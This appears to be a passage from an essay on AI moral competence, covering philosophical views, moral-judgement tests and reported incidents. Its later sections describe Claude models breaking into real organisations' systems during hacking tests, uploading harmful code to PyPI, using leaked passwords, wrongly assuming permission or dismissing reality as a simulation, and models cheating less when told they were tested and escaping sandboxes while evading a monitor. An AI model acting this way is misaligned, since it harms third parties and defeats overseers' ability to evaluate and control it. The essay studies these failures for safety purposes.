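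These results are harder to apply to an agent without experience, because none of these models lacked it in the relevant sense. They had already been trained on a vast record of what people have done to one another and regretted, including memoirs, court reports, novels and doctors' accounts of their patients. Two dozen novels' worth of advice could hardly have taught Claude from nothing what blackmail does to its victims. More likely, the advice led Claude to draw on what it already knew and play the part of a conscientious adviser instead of a scheming machine from science fiction. The effect of changing the AI's name also supports this explanation.

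Claude's use of this record resembles Clarkson's use of what the sailors told him. If the result is moral competence, Claude acquired much of it from other people's practice. That would count against the claim that every agent must practise in real situations to become morally competent, but not against the weaker claim that somebody must have practised in them.

To test the weaker claim, researchers would have to train a model on text with no trace of people harming, advising or forgiving one another, and then give it the constitution. It is hard to imagine what such text would be about, or how a model trained on it could understand a word like "manipulation".

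## How AI systems judge in situations unlike their training

A model can copy the judgments of experienced people without learning their reasons. Suppose a hospital trains an assistant on thousands of requests for patients' records. In every example, the people without a staff badge had no legitimate reason to see the records, so an assistant that refuses anyone without a badge gives the same answers as one that protects patients. The two assistants would differ only when a paramedic without a badge needs to know what an unconscious woman is allergic to. Engineers call such a case out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the examples they trained the system on.

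Unfamiliar situations are a good but imperfect test of competence. An experienced doctor might offend a family on her first day in a country where relatives expect to hear bad news before the patient does, but that would not show that she had only been imitating competence at home. Failing to notice that something was wrong, or noticing and carrying on, would be stronger evidence of that.

### Extending a concept or continuing a practice

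In January 2026, Joe Carlsmith argued that an AI system in an unfamiliar situation often has to do philosophy. People's existing judgements about honesty or harm cover a limited range of cases, much as training data does. Philosophers extend these judgements to unusual cases by looking for reflective equilibrium, and Carlsmith thinks advanced AI systems will constantly need to do something similar.

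Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy because there may be no correct way to extend a concept to new cases. For example, whether scientists may experiment on pigs may not follow from anything people already believe about harm. People can still care whether an AI extends their concepts in a way they would endorse. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to become capable of this by default and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He suggests that teaching them may be less like teaching science than like bringing someone up in a culture, which Aristotle would have said depends on habit.

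Carlsmith doesn't think everything depends on this. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and when it is unsure about a hard case, it can often ask. He also thinks a system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty could be honest enough in the cases that matter. His main exception is manipulation. A system much cleverer than its users will have to judge which ways of influencing them are acceptable, including some that they couldn't understand and so couldn't check for themselves.

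Critics think this is too optimistic. AI systems might overtake people at most things while remaining poor at philosophy, and they might not realize it, in which case they would have no reason to ask for help.

Peli Grietzer looks for stability in practices, meaning whole activities such as mathematics or friendship rather than repeated action with correction. *After Orthogonality*, Grietzer's essay in The Gradient, argues that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either but should take part in practices instead. A practice in this sense consists of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources, connected so that acting well by those standards tends to bring about more good action later.

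Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. Mathematicians value elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear explanations, and these can conflict. But Tao observes that work good in one of these ways tends to lead to work good in others, and that mathematicians can sense when a result is "on to something". Grietzer thinks this tendency of good mathematics to produce more of itself is part of what makes it a single thing worth caring about, much as a healthy tiger's body tends to keep the tiger healthy. On this view, it is backwards to treat the sense of promise as a means of maximizing the number of good theorems.

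Grietzer treats moral virtues the same way, so that caring about honesty means promoting it honestly. An AI system trying to maximize honesty in the world might tell a lie if it made a thousand people more truthful, but an AI that practised honesty would not count that lie as promoting honesty. Honesty held as a practice might also survive further training better, because each honest act would help produce the conditions for the next.

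One difficulty Grietzer raises for the view is that a system devoted to mathematics might try to take over the planet's computers. Grietzer argues that mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude this, but admits that there may be several reasonable places to draw them. Another difficulty is that a system that supports someone else's practice, as a couples' therapist supports a marriage, might harm outsiders for its clients' sake. Grietzer's remedy is to make virtues such as kindness apply whatever else the system is doing.

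A more serious problem is that bad practices can sustain themselves too. In a feud, a man who bravely avenges his brother gives the other family an occasion to be brave, and both families may get better at feuding over generations. Grietzer can say that kindness would forbid the killing, but then kindness must take priority over the feud for some reason other than that it sustains itself. Good practices also don't always sustain themselves. An accountant who honestly reports fraud may lose her job, and her colleagues may learn to keep quiet.

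Carlsmith and Grietzer both expect people to reflect and adjust their judgements, but Grietzer expects them to do so within a practice. Their views might still lead an AI tutor to approach a new case differently. Suppose the tutor could keep a bored student working by inventing a rival student who is slightly ahead of him. Carlsmith would want the tutor to ask whether people would, on reflection, call this manipulation. Grietzer would want it to ask whether encouraging him this way would help him learn and, later, encourage himself. Both questions give the tutor a reason not to invent the rival, but only if it stops to ask them.

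### What tests of moral competence measure

Most tests give a model a moral question and grade its answer. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the columnist's on 50 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. That is a considerable achievement for a model that is now old, but the study didn't test whether the model could notice an ethical problem unprompted, because people who write to an ethics column have already identified one.

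Kilov and colleagues tested whether models could notice the problem for themselves. They compared six leading models of the time with ordinary people and professional philosophers, and scored them on each part of moral judgement. On standard written cases, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new cases that hid the morally important facts among irrelevant ones, and several of the models did significantly worse than the ordinary people. These results date from 2025 and are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can score well on standard cases and still be poor at noticing which facts matter.

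A 2026 paper in *Nature* argues for testing moral competence as well as performance, and sets out a roadmap for doing so. It identifies three obstacles. A model may reproduce moral reasoning it has read without using it to reach its answer. Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. And people across the world reasonably disagree, so a model that serves all of them can't simply match one group's verdicts. The roadmap recommends tests designed to expose imitation and tests that look for positive signs of competence. For example, a tester could change one detail of a familiar dilemma so that it sounds the same but the right answer is reversed, and then change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

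Tests like these still measure what a model says about a case. Some philosophers think that even a perfect score could not show that a machine is virtuous.

### Whether a machine could be fully virtuous

In 2022, Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued on Aristotelian grounds that AI systems can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous. On their account, virtue requires doing the right thing in the right way and with the right feelings. A machine has no feelings, and it does not choose an act for its own sake, as Aristotle says a just person does.

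One reply is that nobody needs full virtue from a machine. Moral competence requires noticing, weighing and reliable action, and a patient who receives excellent care from a machine that feels nothing has lost little of practical importance. The same reply applies to the doctor's duplicate, though the duplicate at least had the doctor's feelings. Another reply is that nobody knows whether a sufficiently complex AI system could have something like feelings. Anyone making the argument has to show that such systems can't, and it isn't enough to point out that they are made of different material from us.

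The first reply depends on the assumption that moral competence can survive without feelings. In people, competence depends a good deal on them. Horror at what one is about to do, for example, can interrupt a plan that seemed reasonable a minute earlier. A machine without feelings would need some other mechanism to do this, and could perhaps have one.

### Break-ins that the models called simulated

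In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's system. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the tests gave them access.

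The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It decided to plant harmful code in PyPI, the public library where most Python software comes from, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the session trying to open an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When it published the code, 15 outside systems installed it. All of them probably belonged to security firms that scan new software. One leaked its passwords, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that firm's live database.

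Soon after settling on this plan, Mythos 5 ran into PyPI's bot protection and noted that this environment seemed like the real internet. It wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and interpreted almost everything afterwards to fit that conclusion. When the security firms' scanners installed its code, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

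Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could judge the evidence better than it did during the incident. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to be a likely sign of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said so in only 1% of its steps. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original model often didn't mention the subject. But silence doesn't explain the whole difference, because the original model called the evidence part of the simulation 72% of the time.

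The researchers also replayed the session with stronger signs that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, these signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only telling it outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped it from uploading the code by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays. In other replays, the researchers asked the model why it was continuing if it thought harm was possible. It withdrew its admission that harm was possible in 56% of these replays and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

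The other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model tried hard to find out whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete replica, and attacked a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, but in replays from that moment it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, which had nearly the same name as its fictional target, but assumed the company had agreed to take part. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

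Anthropic calls the faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It notes that no model hid what it had done or pursued any goal beyond its task, and it thinks these faults are unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. They are still failures of moral competence in the sense used here. Opus 4.7 failed to notice that permission was in question, while Mythos 5 noticed the possibility of harm, at least early on, but gave it almost no weight. Mythos 5 resembles the doctor who misreads a patient's silence because he dreads tears, though Anthropic's evidence about what went on inside the model is too weak to show whether it was deceiving itself in a similar way.

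Mistaking a real situation for a simulation does not fully explain this behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

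### Practice, reasons or attention

Practice may have been part of the problem. Developers train models in many simulated situations, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline a model to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 used a colleague's payment card without clear permission because "it's a sandbox anyway", which was true. Such reasoning appeared in only about 0.025% of its training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic doesn't claim to have found the cause. But the example shows that a model that practices without real stakes could learn to treat harmful actions as acceptable whenever it thinks it is in a simulation.

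Better practice seems to have made one model's reasoning less biased. Anthropic had built some tasks that were blocked for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. It left these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 in simulated tests, while a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8. The tests used new scenarios, so the training carried over to some extent, but a model did the scoring and both versions' scores varied widely.

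Better reasons would have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5. In replays, Opus 4.7 took action against the company's system 69% of the time, but only 23% of the time when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and then it mostly just read pages. It seems to have had the right principle but never checked whether it applied. Mythos 5 had plenty of reasons, but used them to defend what it was already doing, like the lawyer in Haidt's model. Its arguments also worked on an automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the record included its written reasoning, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left just the actions.

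Attention is the closest description of what Mythos 5 lacked. The researchers replayed moments just before harmful actions and added a reminder that everything outside the named systems was off limits. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. It knew the limit but lost track of it while working on the task, much as a trainee on a busy ward may forget to do what she did easily with an actor playing a patient. The reminder was an order, so the model may have obeyed it without seeing anything new about the people it could harm. But the separate copies received no order, and they judged the evidence better after seeing it without the long effort to finish the task.

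This suggests changing the agent's situation as well as the agent. A second model could periodically review the evidence without seeing the first model's justifications. Developers could also make it easy for the agent to stop. When the research model had an explicit option to end a broken task without penalty, it took that option in every replay soon after its target went down. Hospitals similarly let junior doctors hand over a case without embarrassment. Such measures can prevent harm, but a competent agent would sometimes have to notice the danger without them.

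Newer models did better in a simulated version of the hacking task. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only when they said they believed, correctly in this case, that the situation was simulated.

### When a model suspects a test

Those two results don't show what the models would have done to real victims. Most tests of moral competence have the same problem, since a model that recognizes a test may behave well only because someone is watching, like the girl who shares her cake in front of her father.

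Current models often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of models before their release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news article about the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without believing it, and a sensible agent might wonder and then behave as it would have anyway. Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) says that Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

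*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. This statement made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its behaviour improved when it was told the test's true purpose and got worse when it was told a false one. If a model treats a test as a measure of persistence, it may push past a warning that it would have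 followed in real use.

A model that suspects its situation isn't real can become careful, because someone may be evaluating it, or reckless, because nobody can get hurt. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid both by behaving as if the consequences may be real. Tests would be far more informative about a model that did this, but researchers can't establish from tests alone that a model behaves this way.

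They can also monitor models as they work, although this too is getting harder. In one AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards and refused to try in 64% of runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues add that testers shouldn't excuse bad behaviour because the model said it was in a simulation, which Mythos 5 also said when it was on the real internet.
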